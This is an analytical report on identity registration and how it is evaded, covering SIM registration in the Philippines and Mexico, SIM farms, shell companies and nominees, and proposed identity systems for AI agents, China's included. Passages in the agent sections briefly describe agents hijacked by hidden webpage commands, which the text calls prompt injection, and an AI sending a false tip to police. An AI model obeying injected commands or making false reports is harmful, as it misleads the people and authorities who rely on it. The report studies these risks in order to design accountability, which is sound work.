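The Philippines passed its SIM Registration Act in 2022, mainly to stop fraudulent text messages. Anyone who registers with false details faces six months to two years in prison, a fine of up to 300,000 pesos, or both, as *SIM registration ‘not silver bullet’ vs text scams* reports.

By September 2023 the Philippines had more than 118 million registered SIM cards. The Star's *Loophole in SIM card law* (2023) describes a Senate hearing that month where senators watched a video of a police officer activating several cards with an ID that showed a grinning monkey. The head of the telecoms regulator told them that complaints from scam victims had dipped briefly after the July registration deadline but had since risen sharply.

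A proposed Senate resolution, quoted in GMA News' *Gatchalian opposes in-person appearance for SIM registration*, puts the number of text scams in 2024 at 6,157,517, with around 600,000 victims. Registration clearly didn't come close to ending text scams, but without a comparable count from before the law, we can't tell whether it reduced them. The resolution also mentions counterfeit cell sites, devices that imitate a phone mast and can send messages straight to nearby phones, so some scam texts may not involve a SIM card.

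One proposal would make people register in person. That would prevent registrations like the monkey's, but it would do little about pre-registered cards, which somebody registers with genuine papers and then sells. The Star's *Watchdog renews push to limit SIM registration in Philippines to fight scams* (2025) reports that the government's technology department warned of this trade after the law passed, and that police arrested 608 people for cybercrimes between December 2024 and 20 June 2025. Some of them had sold pre-registered cards, but the article doesn't give their number.

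### Mexico's three registers

Mexico has tried to register its phone lines three times. It created the first register in 2009 to fight extortion and kidnapping and repealed it in 2011 because it had not served its purpose, according to CMS's *Controversy in Mexico around the creation of the National Registry*. In 2010 the head of the telecoms regulator estimated that people had registered 10,000 to 50,000 phones under the names of public figures, Banderas News reported. Cerillion's *From anonymity to accountability*, a software vendor's blog post, states that extortion rose by 40% while the register existed. Even if that figure is right, it is hard to attribute the rise to the register, but the figure gives no sign that the register deterred extortion.

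The second register, which the president approved in April 2021, would have included biometric data. The Supreme Court struck it down a year later. Access Now's *Mexico’s president can prevent a privacy disaster* reports that the judges took into account that no court's permission was required to see the data, that less invasive alternatives existed, and that it was risky for the state to hold a biometric database.

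The current scheme began on 9 January 2026 and seems designed to avoid those objections. Phone companies keep the records, which contain only the customer's phone number, name and national identity code (CURP). The regulator says that access requires a court order. Lines can be registered to companies as well as individuals, so the recorded holder can be a shell company.

In early June, less than a month before the deadline, people had registered only 56.7 million of Mexico's 154 million cell phone lines. *Imparable, mercado negro de chips; ven fracaso en el registro de celulares* (Villa y Caña, 2026) found dozens of social media advertisements for SIM cards that were supposedly already registered, priced from 50 pesos (about $3) to 400 pesos. The government then extended the deadline to staggered dates from mid-August to late December, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico extends cell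 phone registration deadline as millions remain unregistered*.

The regulator replied that the cards on sale were either scams or older lines that were not yet registered and would soon stop working (Cuarto Poder, *Mercado negro de chips registrados es investigado*). This is probably true of many of them, but that same month a journalist found their own CURP illegally linked to a black-market SIM card (El Imparcial, *Periodista descubre que su CURP está vinculada ilegalmente a un chip vendido*, 2026).

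El Punto Crítico's *Persiste venta informal de SIMs sin registro oficial* (2026) recounts that a customer named Benjamín went to a phone company's shop in August to transfer two lines. The staff offered him two SIM cards already registered to someone else, and when he refused, they gave him two unregistered ones as part of a promotion. Traders nearby were selling unregistered cards for 50 pesos. If the planned cut-offs go ahead, unregistered cards will stop working, but cards registered to a stranger will keep working and should become more valuable.

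Some Mexicans have looked to foreign eSIMs, which are downloaded to a phone and need no plastic card, to get round the scheme, according to El Imparcial's *Luego de que Sheinbaum impuso el registro obligatorio de celulares con CURP* (2026). Even so, registration had reached 107.8 million lines by 5 December, more than the 103.2 million people in Mexico who use a mobile phone, according to Periódico Correo's *México vincula 107 millones de líneas móviles al registro obligatorio de celulares* (2026). That total shows wide compliance, but not how many lines are in the name of the person who uses them. It is too early to say whether extortion has fallen.

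### What prices reveal about the checks

Websites also use phone numbers to limit fake accounts. Most text a code to the applicant's number before opening an account. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards, known as SIM farms, receive these codes and pass them to buyers for a fee. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in Science, introduced an index of their daily prices, covering 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

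The price of a verification varies widely by country. In the year to July 2025, it averaged $4.93 with a Japanese number and $3.24 with an Australian one, but only $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules, but the comparison can't separate the two causes. Russia also requires buyers of SIM cards to identify themselves, yet its numbers were the cheapest of the five, so a poorly enforced rule probably adds very little to the price.

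Buyers can also choose numbers from whichever country is cheapest. An American reading a Facebook post about an election usually can't see that the account was registered with an 8-cent Russian number. WhatsApp and Telegram show the number, so a fraudster who wants to look local has to buy a local one. In the month before national elections, the price of numbers rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, while the researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. A high price can therefore reflect high demand as well as strict checks.

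Advertised prices can be misleading too. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At 21%, a buyer needs almost five attempts per account on average, so if the vendor charges for failures, the real price is almost five times the advertised one. Much of the difference depends on the type of number. Platforms have learned to block cheap virtual numbers from business phone services, but they can hardly tell a physical SIM card in a SIM farm from one in an ordinary user's phone.

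One SIM card can also serve many accounts. *Identity Amortization* (2026) calculates the effect using prices from an older study of Google accounts. A single verification code cost 14 cents and could verify only one account. A SIM card cost 14 to 42 cents in bulk, but 58% of abusive accounts belonged to groups of at least five that shared a number. At five accounts per card, the cost is 3 to 8 cents each. Stricter identity checks that added a dollar to the price of a card would add only 20 cents per account. Google could raise that to the full dollar by allowing only one account per number, but the buyer could still use the number on hundreds of other platforms. The cost of identity checks would be spread in the same way if one person's credential could cover hundreds of AI agents.

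A buyer can skip the sign-up check altogether by taking over an existing account. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found more than 38,000 accounts listed on marketplaces that anyone can visit, and fewer than 100 on underground forums. So many sellers working in the open suggests that they have little fear of being caught. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a Chinese-language wholesaler that sells TikTok accounts labelled as having passed real-name verification, with automatic delivery around the clock. (The next section covers stand-in owners in China's identity system for agents.)

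Laws aimed at the vendors may do more than identity checks at the point of sale. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, the vendors suspended verifications with Russian numbers in September 2025, but those based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. Britain passed Europe's first law against SIM farms in April 2025, and the price index should eventually show whether it has any effect.

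### How a company hides its owner

A company can own property, hold a bank account and be sued, much as a person can. A shell company can do all of this with no staff or products. Most shell companies are legal and have an ordinary purpose, such as holding shares in other businesses. They become a problem when nobody can identify the beneficial owner, the individual who ultimately controls the company.

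Suppose a corrupt minister wants to buy a villa. A corporate service provider, a firm that forms companies for customers, sets up a British company to buy it. A second company, in another country, owns the British company's shares. The provider also supplies a nominee, a stand-in who serves as director or holds shares on someone else's instructions. An investigator who looks up the villa finds the British company, then the nominee and the foreign company. Every entry is true, but none names the minister. The investigator has to ask the provider, which may never have seen the minister's passport. One provider told researchers that "no information is taken, so none can be given".

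Missing information about who controls a company can end an investigation. In December 2009 the authorities in Bangkok searched a plane and found North Korean weapons bound for Iran. A New Zealand shell company had leased the plane, but there was no information on who controlled the company.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, requires countries to ensure that authorities can find beneficial owners. Over 180 countries have committed to its standards. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, tested whether providers follow these standards by sending 7,466 emails from 21 fictitious consultants to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company to limit liability, reduce taxes and keep their affairs confidential, and asked about the price and which identity documents the provider needed.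 The researchers randomly varied the customer's nationality and other details, so that some customers looked harmless and others resembled corrupt officials or people financing terrorism.

Of the providers that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, give a breakdown that helps explain these figures, although its total is slightly lower, at 7,146 approaches:

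| Outcome | Approaches | Share of replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reply | 4,365 | n/a |
| Refused the business | 747 | 27% |
| Asked for a certified copy of photo ID | about 690 | 25% |
| Accepted an uncertified copy | about 730 | 26% |
| Asked for no ID | 616 | 22% |

The 48% thus seems to include providers that wanted a copy of a passport but didn't require anyone to certify it. That is a much smaller failure than asking for nothing. On the other hand, the replies include refusals. Providers required no identification in 30% of the roughly 2,030 replies that showed a willingness to do business. The experiment measured offers, and some providers might have asked for more before forming a company.

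A customer had to approach about 11 providers on average to find one that would sell an untraceable company. In offshore financial centres, which have a reputation for secrecy, it took more than 25 attempts, compared with about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD. American providers rarely answered. Of the 660 that did, 274 asked for no identification, only 62 asked for any, and the rest refused. Several countries that regulate providers had near-perfect records, so the rules can work when enforced.

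Reminding providers of the rules made no difference, even when the email mentioned penalties, but offering extra money to get round the rules sharply reduced demands for certified ID. One provider answered a customer who fitted the profile of a terrorist financier by offering to form the company anonymously "for an extra $25".

The researchers repeated the test in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new laws on ownership. Providers made an offer without requiring identification in 10% of all approaches, up from 8.7%, and demanded certified documents in 5.6%, down from 9.7%. Findley and colleagues treat the comparison as tentative because the two lists of providers differed, but they found no sign of improvement. Many governments had meanwhile created registers of beneficial owners without checking the entries, and the British register contained false ones, such as a Mr Jesus Christ, resident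 in Heaven.

### Ownership rules in the United States and Britain

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to make companies report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the financial crime unit of the US Treasury. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and announced it would delete the information Americans had already supplied, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). The Treasury presented this as relief for millions of small business owners, and most of the people who had to file were not hiding anything.

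Only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States still have to report their owners, and they needn't name American ones, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains. The exemption depends on where a company was formed, regardless of who controls it, so a foreign fraudster can avoid reporting by forming one in Delaware, one of the states whose providers did especially badly in the experiment.

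Britain has moved in the opposite direction. Since 18 November 2025, directors and people with significant control of a company have had to prove their identity to Companies House, the national company register. They can do this online through the government's sign-in service or through an authorised provider. Companies House estimated that 6 to 7 million people would need to verify within a year, and expected it to take most of them a few minutes.

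*Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) reports that 55% of directors but only 42% of people with significant control had told Companies House of their verified identity by the end of June 2026. The deadline for the rest was 17 November. The UK government's *Progress made in cleaning up Companies House register* reports that nearly 4 million people had verified their identity and linked their appointments, and that 151,000 company addresses had been removed since March 2024 to protect people from identity hijacking. These figures count verifications and removals, so they don't show whether fraud has fallen.

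Identity checks should remove directors with false names, such as Mr Christ, and they make it harder to appoint a stranger as director without that person's knowledge. Linking each person's appointments may also expose someone who sits on the boards of hundreds of unrelated companies. But a nominee with a valid passport still passes, because the check establishes who the person is, not whose instructions they follow. If these checks had existed in 2017, they might have stopped the certificate seller from impersonating young British companies, but probably not from paying people to set up new ones.

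### Who bears the harm

Philippine authorities found 28,000 SIM cards at an offshore gambling operator that they believed was running scams. Biometric Update's *Filipino MP urges crackdown on unregistered SIMs as first actionable case discovered* reports that the justice secretary promised to pursue the cards' registered owners. Some of those people may have been scammers, but others could have sold a card for a little cash or not known that someone had used their details. The police can't use the register to distinguish between them.

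A poor person who sells a registered SIM card takes on most of the risk for very little money. The seller's name stays in the phone company's files even if the buyer throws the card away after a week. Someone who sold a card in a market probably never learned the buyer's name, whereas a car's registered keeper can often tell the police who was driving. A person who was deceived into registering a card may not even know that it exists. When Mexico introduced its second register, a critic quoted by San Miguel Times warned that the authorities would presume the registered person responsible for any crime linked to the number.

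Stand-in directors are in a similar position. The authorities can fine or prosecute the person on the register, while whoever gave the orders forms another company for a few hundred dollars. Better identity checks make the stand-in easier to find, which may help the police if the stand-in can identify the recruiter. The checks are less useful to a fraud victim who sues and wins, because a stand-in who needed the money can rarely pay damages.

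Honest people can also lose their phone service for not registering, even if nobody misuses their name. Mexico's regulator calls the mobile phone the "access key" to banking, transport apps and online shopping. If the country still has 154 million lines, about 46 million were unregistered on 5 December, only weeks before the last cut-off. Many are probably spare or abandoned, but some belong to people who have no other phone.

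## Agent identifiers and China's national identity system for agents

Cars, domain names and phone numbers usually last for years, which gives an issuer time to record who is responsible for them, but an AI agent may exist for only two minutes. One model can also run as thousands of copies at once, each following different instructions. Anyone designing a register of agents therefore has to decide what counts as one agent before recording who is responsible for it.

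### An ID for each running instance

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system. An instance is roughly one chat session, with one user and one history of exchanges, so someone who opens a second chat starts another instance. The paper proposed IDs at this level because instances of the same system can behave very differently. One may be following a user's malicious instructions, and another may have read a webpage with hidden commands that hijacked it (an attack called prompt injection), while thousands of others work normally.

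Existing identifiers don't distinguish well between agent instances. A service can block the access code an agent's software uses, but that code identifies a user or device only at that service, so the agent can continue elsewhere. A user account covers everything the user's agents do at a service, so it doesn't show which agent malfunctioned.

Under the proposal, an ID has two parts. The identifier is a unique string combining a code for the system and a code for the instance. The attributes are facts about the instance, or links to them. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with the developer's description of the system, a database of incidents involving it, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. This list omits the user's name, which they think may belong in an ID only when the stakes are high, such as when an agent controls critical infrastructure. They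 think that perhaps only government authorities should be able to read the name in those cases. Otherwise the deployer, the company that runs the system for its users, could privately record who was behind each instance, as a domain registrar does for a customer whose details are hidden.

In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates sub-agents, some of them through other AI companies, and the phone service stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of its calls. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and ask its deployer who the user is. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably find the user by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time. The scammer could also choose a deployer that doesn't issue IDs.

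Suppose a bank receives an ID from an agent that wants to make a payment. The bank can rely on it only if four conditions hold:

1. The ID is exactly as its author created it.
2. The author is who the ID claims.
3. The ID belongs to the instance that is presenting it.
4. The bank trusts the author.

Tampering breaks the first condition. For example, someone might delete the link to a past incident while the ID is being sent to the bank. ID spoofing breaks the second, because an attacker writes an ID and claims that a reputable deployer issued it. Instance spoofing breaks the third, because the attacker copies a genuine ID and attaches it to their own agent.

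An encrypted connection prevents tampering, and a digital signature exposes a made-up ID. Instance spoofing, in which an attacker copies a real ID, is harder to stop because the deployer's signature is part of the ID and remains valid when copied. Chan and colleagues suggest binding the ID to each output, as the C2PA standard does for images and video, so that an ID copied from one message won't match another.

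No signature can satisfy the fourth condition. Chan and colleagues set it aside, along with the question of whether the attributes are accurate. Many failures in the older schemes involved these issues, including when Lingo put valid signatures on the fake Biden calls.

They also concede that people could lend their IDs, or use a trusted agent to buy something and then hand it over, much as an adult can buy alcohol for a teenager. They expect the risk to the lender's reputation to discourage this. That risk would probably deter a business with regular customers, but not somebody who sells an ID and never needs it again.

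Self-run agents are a more serious problem because the proposal relies on deployers, and someone who runs an agent on their own computer has no deployer. Chan and colleagues describe a user who combines instances from several deployers into one system without any of them noticing, which is close to what the operator of MJ Rathbun did. They suggest a free service, modelled on Let's Encrypt, that would automatically issue IDs to such users. These IDs would be easy to get but, like free website certificates, they wouldn't show who was behind an agent, only that two messages came from the same agent.

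They therefore recommend only that services experiment with IDs where agents can do the most damage, such as when making large payments or contacting people, and still admit agents without one, perhaps with a limit on how many requests they can make. They also warn that investigators who trust a weak ID system too much could accuse innocent users who lack the means to defend themselves. Mr X had a similar problem with his copied number plate.

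### Adding a person to the ID

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make "traceable identity" one of ten principles for managing agents in the Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety with more than 100 contributors. Under this principle, people should be able to find out "which agent did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation". This requires identifying the principal, whose details the 2024 proposal mostly left in the deployer's files. Bengio and colleagues want identifiers to help people check which agent they are dealing with, attribute acts afterwards, and intervene when an agent malfunctions. The accompanying credentials should expire, state what the agent may do, and be impossible for the agent to pass on.

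They also acknowledge that some systems create, copy and destroy agents too quickly for lasting credentials to be practical. Temporary credentials would solve that problem, but the record of who was behind each agent would have to last much longer. For example, a short-lived agent and its credential would have been gone long before the Philadelphia police learned of Claude's false tip.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, try to connect a human owner to each agent cryptographically. A signature alone wouldn't show who was operating the agent or whether someone had replaced its program. Their design has three parts:

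- The agent stores a biometric template of its owner, such as facial features, and checks it before letting anyone operate the agent.
- The owner passes an identity check and registers on a blockchain, a shared public ledger whose entries nobody can quietly change. Each agent gets its own entry, which points to the owner's.
- When the agent deals with a stranger, it presents a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. The proof shows that the registered program is the one running and that the operator passed the biometric check. A separate credential states what the owner has permitted.

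They built a prototype and report that checking a proof takes milliseconds. This is more secure than a signature, because a thief who copies the key can't simply attach it to a different program. But the registered program can still do harm. An agent running its registered code may follow commands hidden in a webpage, and an owner who passes the face check may not know what the agent later publishes.

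The blockchain also creates a privacy risk. It doesn't include the owner's name, but every agent's entry gives the address of the owner's entry, so anyone could probably list all the agents that belong to one person. If someone identified the owner through one agent, they would know who owned the others too, and the owner couldn't delete the entries.

Lin and colleagues contrast their design with ERC-8004, another standard for registering agents on a blockchain. They acknowledge that ERC-8004 validates agents on-chain, but argue that it doesn't tie an agent's actions to a human who is legally liable for them. Such a register can still help people recognise an agent they have dealt with before.

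### How China's system links an agent to its owner

A system designed by Chinese state bodies hides the link between an AI agent and its owner from the public. The state checks the owner's identity, and businesses learn only that the agent has a verified owner. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works. The lead author founded and runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop the system and holds shares in the joint venture that operates it. The other three authors work for Chinese state bodies involved in the system. They are frank about its weaknesses, but outsiders can't inspect it, so this account of how it works depends on theirs.

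The Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry, checks identities through a national online service that is also meant for ordinary websites and apps. *New measure to ensure online safety* (Wang, 2025) reports that six government departments issued its rules. The rules, officially published by the ministry as *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (公安部, 2025), took effect on 15 July 2025. They provide for a code of letters and digits that corresponds to a person but doesn't show their name or other identity details.

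The State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under China's economic planning agency, links agents to people. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which manages the .cn domain, gives each agent an address that looks like an email address.

Suppose Li runs a noodle shop in Chengdu and wants an agent to order flour:

1. Li opens the SIC's application, which sends her to the ministry's. The ministry checks her identity, including with a face scan, and sends the SIC a reference number and a confirmation that she is a real person. It doesn't send her name. The SIC will always get the same reference number for Li, while any other service that uses the ministry's checks will get a different one.
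2. The SIC gives Li a pseudonymous ID. She doesn't have to repeat the identity check for later agents.
3. Li installs the SIC's connector software on her own computer. Her agent has a secret key, which it keeps, and a public key, which she registers with the SIC. The SIC then issues a credential that binds the public key to her pseudonymous ID.
4. The agent places an order with a wholesaler that requires accountable agents. It uses the credential to generate a new proof for that call, and the wholesaler checks that a verified person is behind the agent. The wholesaler keeps a record of the proof but doesn't learn Li's name.

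If the SIC revokes the credential, the agent's next call to such a wholesaler fails. After the flour order, information about Li and her agent is spread among four parties:

| Party | What it holds | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministry of Public Security | Li's identity and her reference number | Any record of her agents |
| SIC | The reference number, her pseudonymous ID, and the agent's key and address | Li's name |
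| CNNIC | The agent's address and public key | Any link to Li |
| Wholesaler | Proofs of the agent's calls | Any link to Li |

For companies, the system checks the state's register of organisations instead of using a face scan. He and colleagues say little about this route because company details are mostly public. But nominees and shell companies can also hide who is behind an agent.

Suppose Li's agent places hundreds of false orders and the wholesaler reports it. An investigating authority makes a legal demand to the SIC, which looks up the agent and hands over the reference number. The authority then makes a separate demand to the ministry, which matches the number to Li's name, so only the authority sees both halves of the record.

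This has advantages over the older registers. A thief would need both the SIC's database of agents and the ministry's database of names to link an agent to a person, whereas a single break-in at a domain registrar can expose both a customer's name and their domains. Cloning is also harder, because a copied agent address is useless without the secret key. A thief who takes over Li's computer could still use the key, but He and colleagues largely leave this case out of their analysis.

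The proofs cover only calls to services that request them. If an agent posts on a website that doesn't check for them, investigators would need ordinary evidence to connect the post to the agent. He and colleagues write that the connector ensures no agent can bypass the identity layer, but that can be true only of agents whose owners have installed it. A malicious owner can leave an agent unlinked and use it on services that accept such agents.

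### Why its designers want attribution

He and colleagues argue that for fraud, injury and breach of contract, only attribution has legal force. They define attribution as a reliable path, under legal safeguards, from a harmful act to a definite legal person. They compare it with three other ways of making agents accountable: letting people watch what agents do, giving agents public reputations, and blocking harmful acts in advance. All three help, but an activity log or a bad rating doesn't give someone who lost their savings to a fraudulent agent anyone to sue. Blocking misses some harmful acts, and their victims need someone to hold responsible.

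A legal remedy does need a defendant, but the defendant doesn't have to be the agent's principal. Registered keepers of cars already pay parking penalties incurred by other drivers, and phone companies are held responsible for their customers' calls. A legislature could make a deployer or payment service pay for harm done by any agent it let through without a verified owner. Victims would then have someone to sue even if nobody knew who ran the agent, and deployers and payment services would have a reason to ask who owns each agent.

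Attribution doesn't guarantee a remedy either. The person it identifies may have no money or live abroad. It also does little about harms too small to justify a legal case, such as a false tip that wastes a few minutes of an officer's time. Blocking is more useful for those than an investigation that costs far more than the harm.

### Stand-ins and shared keys

Tracing an agent leads to the person whose face the ministry scanned, who may not be the person giving the agent orders. He and colleagues expect a black market in verified identities, like those that other real-name systems have produced, and they admit that checking each person only once makes the problem worse. A stand-in who passes the check can then link any number of agents to their identity.

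If a recruiter pays a stand-in $200 to pass the face scan and then links 1,000 agents to that person's name, the stand-in costs 20 cents per agent. If the ministry required a new scan for every agent, the recruiter would have to bring the stand-in back a thousand times, and many stand-ins would demand more money or quit. But an honest business with a thousand agents would also have to complete a thousand scans.

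The SIC could make stand-ins more expensive without repeating the scans. All of one person's agents share a reference number, so the SIC can see when someone, such as a noodle shop owner, suddenly links 1,000 agents, even though it doesn't know the person's name. It could then investigate or set a limit. Recruiters would probably spread their agents across more people, as SIM farms spread their traffic across many cards, but each extra person would add to their costs.

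Sub-agents are harder to tell apart. If Li's ordering agent creates 40 helpers that use the same connector, they also use its key, and their proofs look identical to the parent's. A court could still hold Li responsible, since all 40 lead to him or her, but an engineer would struggle to work out which helper a malicious webpage had hijacked. Revoking the shared credential would also stop the 39 that were working properly. Chan and colleagues proposed links between parent and child instances, which would distinguish the helpers, but users could avoid those links by copying instructions into a new session by hand.

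### Banning an owner without knowing who it is

If the wholesaler bans Li's agent, she can link a new one the same afternoon, and the wholesaler can't tell that it belongs to the same person. He et al. concede that platforms therefore can't ban an owner and that an owner's bad reputation doesn't carry over to their next agent. In this respect the system is worse for businesses than ordinary user accounts, which at least require a banned customer to find another email address or phone number before returning.

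The SIC can use the reference number to block all of an owner's agents at once without learning the owner's name. Its procedures allow this only when an authorised government agency formally requests it. A wholesaler that received a few false orders would have to persuade such an agency to act, which is unlikely to be worth the trouble.

This also gives a government a large power, because someone whose business runs on agents could lose all of them at once. He and colleagues acknowledge that several rules are still unsettled: which agencies may ask for a block, whether a block cancels existing credentials or only prevents new ones, how an owner can appeal, and whether anyone will publish figures on its use.

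The design could let platforms ban owners without learning who they are. The ministry already gives each participating service a different number for the same person. If the wholesaler also received its own number for Li, it could recognise her next agent without learning her name or being able to match its records with those of other businesses. (Personhood credentials, which the next section covers, can work in a similar way.) The drawback for Li is that the wholesaler could connect all the agents she used there.

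### What victims can find out

A person harmed by a linked agent can't find out who owns it and has to persuade the authorities to start a trace. He and colleagues defend this as necessary for privacy, because any method that let victims identify owners would also let stalkers, advertisers and curious shopkeepers do the same.

The defence is reasonable if the authorities respond to ordinary complaints, but He and colleagues give conflicting signals about whether they would. Their argument for attribution covers injury and breach of contract, which are often matters for a civil lawsuit. Yet when they warn that tracing could spread beyond its original purpose, they describe a power created for serious crime that might spread to, for example, civil disputes. A system limited to serious crime would do little for a wholesaler with unpaid orders, but if any civil claimant can start a trace, someone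 could invent a claim to unmask a critic's agent.

Courts elsewhere face the same problem when people ask them to identify anonymous users, and they can weigh the strength of the claim against the harm of disclosure. A Chinese court could presumably do the same. But the person being traced isn't told during the trace, so they can't argue that the claim is false before the authorities learn their name.

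The system offers even less to a victim in another country. Europe doesn't recognise the identity of an agent linked in China, and countries have no agreement to honour each other's agent identities. He et al. predict that countries with strong legal protections will have to refuse tracing requests from countries without them, unless the requests meet the refusing countries' own standards. The market for agents would then split between these two groups of countries. If they are right, a fraudster could evade tracing by targeting people in the other group.

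### Privacy without names

An identifier can reveal a lot about someone even without their name. Chan and colleagues point out that the times and details of an agent's activity may be enough to identify its user, and that services could track an agent's ID across many interactions, much as cookies track people across websites. They also worry that businesses could use the information to rank users and wrongly turn some away. Advertisers might try to influence the agents of people whose habits they have learned.

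The Chinese system has a version of this problem because an agent keeps the same public address everywhere. If Li's agent orders flour, books her dentist and pays her daughter's school fees, the three businesses could combine their records and probably work out whose agent it is. She could reduce the risk by using a separate agent for each, since businesses don't see the pseudonymous ID that links her agents. Sub-agents that share a key would not protect her this way.

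Using separate agents hides nothing from the SIC, which can combine the records of all Li's linked agents into a single profile. The SIC could avoid this, according to He and colleagues, by using a new reference number for each agent, but that would complicate tracing and make it harder to block all of one owner's agents. It would also remove the SIC's easiest way to spot a stand-in with a thousand agents. The current design favours making stand-ins easier to spot over privacy from the register, although the SIC does not yet use the records to look for stand-ins.

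The ministry's face-scanning software may also fail to recognise some people, who then can't link an agent or use services that require one. He and colleagues note that face recognition is documented to work less well for some groups than for others.

### When the state demands both halves

He and colleagues state that Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both the ministry and the SIC, and that nothing in the software prevents them from identifying anyone. The design slows tracing and leaves a record at each agency, but it doesn't stop the authorities from tracing thousands of people at once if the law allows it.

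The separation is also weaker when the police are investigating, because the Ministry of Public Security, which holds the names, is the police ministry. To find out who owns an agent, an officer would need an outside body, the SIC, for only one of the two steps. The officer's own ministry would handle the other, and it seems less likely to refuse.

Even an honest inspector would have trouble finding abuse, because each agency may log its own step but nobody currently has the power to combine the two logs and see who traced whom. The separation that protects Li's privacy also protects an official who traced her without a good reason. He and colleagues say the system still needs regular reviews of who may trace and why, published totals, and an independent body that could demand both logs.

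A threshold scheme would offer stronger protection. Suppose five bodies each held part of a secret key, and at least three had to use their parts together to reveal an owner's name. Two of them could not reveal the name even if ordered to, whereas the Chinese system relies only on rules and procedures to prevent disclosure. He and colleagues accept that a threshold scheme resists abuse better, but they chose the existing design because the ministry's service already worked that way. They add that the state would probably appoint all five bodies anyway. That is a fair point about China, but a country with independent courts could choose more independent key holders.

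They also offer a test for when to use escrow, their term for an arrangement in which the state keeps the identities and releases them only through a legal process. The test is whether people face a greater threat from businesses than from the state, and whether courts can restrain the authorities. Where courts can't, their advice is "do not deploy escrow here". If the state is the greater threat, they prefer a system like the European Union's digital identity wallet, in which people hold their own credentials and choose what to show. For their purposes, the wallet's weakness is that a person who has done something wrong can choose to show nothing.

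He and his colleagues decline to say whether China passes their own test, because they say this requires legal analysis beyond their expertise. Three of the four work for state bodies and the fourth has a financial stake in the system, so they would have had difficulty publishing a negative answer. They do state the harshest reading themselves: "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". They reply that linking is voluntary, that businesses really are shut out, and that neither agency can identify an owner alone. These points address concerns about companies much better than concerns about the government.

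### The launch and the separate national standards

He and his colleagues planned to launch the system publicly between July and September 2026, and wrote that all its mechanisms were working in internal tests. No launch seems to have been announced by early December, so it is unclear whether anyone outside those tests has linked an agent. They intend to publish figures after the launch, including how often authorities traced an owner, although government secrecy rules may reduce some of these to rough ranges. They promised not to treat zero traces as proof of success, because it could also mean that hardly anyone was using the system.

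China has also been issuing "digital ID cards" for agents under a separate set of national standards, GB/Z 185-2026. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the State Administration for Market Regulation released the standards on 26 June. They are mainly meant to let agents from different companies work together. According to *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (蔡, 2026), the seven standards cover the overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, descriptions of what an agent can do, finding other agents, working with them, and using tools. The standards are voluntary guidance. By late July, organisers had issued the first 2,000 or so identity codes to agents in important industries.

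An identity code under these standards gives an agent a unique number, whereas the SIC's system is a service, already running, that checks a person's face and links that person to an agent's key. A code makes an agent traceable to a responsible person only if whoever issues it checks the applicant and keeps a record. 蔡 calls the codes traceable but doesn't describe the checks. The two schemes are easy to confuse because the market regulator is also involved in the SIC's system, where its data service verifies companies that want to link agents.

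Other Chinese bodies are building registers. Bengio and colleagues report that a 2026 guide from the Cyberspace Administration of China calls for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, capabilities and certificates. The listed details describe the product rather than the person using it. *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*, an article in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报, reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology has opened its own agent identity network to outside users. An agent could end up with identifiers from several bodies. If services accepted any of them, a dishonest owner could register with the body that has the weakest checks, as phishers do with domain registrars.

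In July 2026, linking an agent through the SIC was voluntary. He and colleagues state that no law required it and that the system did not prohibit running an unlinked agent. Linking will become less voluntary in practice if more services require a proof. If the main shopping and payment platforms did, a shopkeeper like Li could hardly run a useful agent without one.

A later report suggests that some kind of identification may be becoming compulsory. Winzheng's *MIIT Notice No. 42* (2026) reported in November that China's industry ministry now requires identity codes on devices sold with an AI agent already installed. The article comes from a site that appears to publish machine-written news, so it is weak evidence without the text of the notice. Even if it is accurate, a code on a phone doesn't show that the owner has linked an agent through the SIC, and the rule as described wouldn't cover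 agents installed later. If a future law makes linking compulsory, He and colleagues say, someone will have to reassess whether the system is justified, because people could no longer stay untraceable by leaving their agents unlinked.

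## Signed proof that a person authorised an agent

In China's system, the wholesaler can check that a verified person is behind Li's agent, but not whether Li wanted any flour. A shop that takes orders from agents needs to know both, because a customer who never wanted the goods may refuse to pay for them. Several groups of engineers propose solving this with a delegation token, a signed credential that identifies the person and the agent and lists what the agent may do.

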